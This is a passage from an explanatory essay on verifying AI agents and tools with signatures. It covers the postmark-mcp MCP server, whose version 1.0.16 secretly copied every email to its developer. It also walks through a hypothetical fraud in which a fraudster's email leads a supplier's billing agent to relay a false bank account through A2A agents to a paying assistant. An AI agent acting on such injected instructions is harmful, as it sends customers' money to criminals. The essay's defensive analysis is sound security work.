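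In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. The institute lists MCP among the standards to consider and asks the public how to limit prompt injection. The paper proposes a project but sets no requirements, so companies still have to choose their own rules.

### A tool that changed after users approved it

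An identity check is most useful when somebody first connects a tool. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the commercial service Postmark. An independent developer had published the server without Postmark's involvement. People were downloading it about 1,500 times a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript code.

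The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The new version came from the same account under the same name, so a check on the publisher's identity would have passed. Users whose software updated automatically would have had no reason to notice.

Names in MCP's registry start with the publisher's account or domain, so a careful user could have seen more easily that Postmark wasn't the publisher. The registry wouldn't have revealed the change in version 1.0.16.

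A company can protect itself better by approving a fingerprint of the exact code and refusing to run any other version until someone has reviewed it. This takes time and delays security fixes along with harmful changes. It also works only for code that runs on the company's own computers. If the tool's owner runs it remotely, the owner can change what it does without changing anything the company can fingerprint. The company then has to rely on limits outside the tool, such as giving the tool access only to the emails it needs to send.

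### One notice, two companies

Suppose the supplier also uses AI agents. Its billing agent sends the notice of a new bank account over A2A to the customer's purchasing agent, which summarises it for the assistant that makes payments. If both companies sign everything they can, the assistant's software could check six signatures:

| What is signed | Signer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the supplier's domain | A certificate authority | Is this server really at the supplier's domain? |
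| Agent Card | The supplier | Is this the supplier's billing agent, at the right address? |
| The notice | The billing agent | Did that agent send exactly this text to this customer today? |
| The new account number | The supplier's finance department | Do the people responsible for the account vouch for it? |
| The summary | The purchasing agent | Did the customer's own agent write this? |
| The payment details | The user | May the assistant make this exact payment? |

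A signed Agent Card covers neither the notice nor the account number, so the two companies would have to agree on how to sign them.

Suppose a fraudster emails the billing agent, poses as the supplier's finance director and asks it to tell customers about a new account. The billing agent accepts the email as real and sends the notice. The certificate, the card and the signature on the notice are genuine. The purchasing agent then writes that the supplier's verified billing agent has confirmed a new account, and signs that statement too. Five of the six signatures are valid, but the user reads the summary and approves a payment to the fraudster.

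The finance department's signature is missing. The customer's own trust labels can't reveal the problem, because the fraudster's words passed through the supplier's system and came out looking like the supplier's own. The payment software will stop the transfer only if it has a rule requiring the finance department's signature on a new account number.

The customer should also get the finance department's public key when the two companies sign their contract, because a fraudster could send their own key along with a false notice. The signed statement needs a date too.

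The assistant can also check a signature on the account number however many agents have relayed it, provided that they pass on the signed statement word for word. A careless or hijacked agent can lose the statement, but it can't change the number without the assistant's software detecting the change. The losses that Hooper and Laplace calculated for long chains of reporters therefore don't affect the assistant's knowledge of what the finance department signed, though they still apply to everything the agents put in their own words.

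The finance department could itself be deceived, or a criminal could steal its key, so the phone call is still worth making.

### How widely should agents require signatures?

The main argument for wide adoption is that it makes a missing signature more suspicious. Suppose that genuine suppliers sign 55% of their notices, about the share of American phone calls that arrive signed, and that fraudsters can't sign any. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a notice is genuine by 0.45, but software that refused all unsigned notices would also reject 45% of genuine ones. If genuine suppliers signed 99% of their notices, the multiplier would be 0.01, and software could reasonably refuse unsigned notices. Web encryption came close to this level of adoption before Chrome began asking users for permission to open unencrypted public sites.

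Signatures also make it easier to hold somebody responsible. A company that receives a false signed notice can tell which organisation's key signed it, block that key and complain to its owner. Without signatures, the sender can claim that someone else forged the notice, whether the sender is a fraudster or an honest supplier whose agent made a mistake.

The same rule would shut out honest people who can't sign or who get a poor rating through no fault of their own. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for phone calls, told the FCC that its deaf users' calls might receive a C rating and that phone companies might block them as spam. TNS reports that smaller and rural carriers struggle to afford the newer networks that carry signatures. If large companies' agents accept only notices signed by a short list of approved companies, a small supplier may have to pay one of them to reach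 its own customers.

C2PA is aware of this danger and says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust media less for lacking credentials. But its answer to whether readers should distrust such media begins with "Maybe". That is honest, because if most genuine photographs carried credentials, people would suspect a photograph without them, whatever C2PA intended.

Signatures can also reduce anonymity. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights defender films police violence, and an organisation removes the details that identify the defender before using the video as evidence. The core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, though extensions allow it. Similarly, if agents used a separate signing key for each user, websites could link all the visits that a user's agent makes. A key for the agent's operator reveals less, but a site that wants to block one abusive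 user may then have to block everyone else who uses that agent.

False confidence is probably the most serious risk of signatures for an agent that makes payments. Robocallers want an A attestation because other people's software treats it as a good sign, and the FCC warns that wrong attestations may "lend false legitimacy to bad actors". As with the browser padlock, a model or user who sees "verified billing agent" may check the account number less carefully, leaving the company less safe than it would be without the signature.

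For two companies that already do business, most of these difficulties are small. They know each other's names, they can exchange keys when they sign the contract, and they can write down which key may be used to sign account numbers. Adams and Levine found that ARC was also somewhat useful in particular relationships of this kind, although it failed on the open internet.

Some people on the open web have good reasons not to give their names, so it makes more sense to let an agent read unsigned pages but restrict what it may do because of them, as information-flow control does. A small supplier that can't sign its notices needn't be excluded either, since the customer can confirm a new account number by phone.
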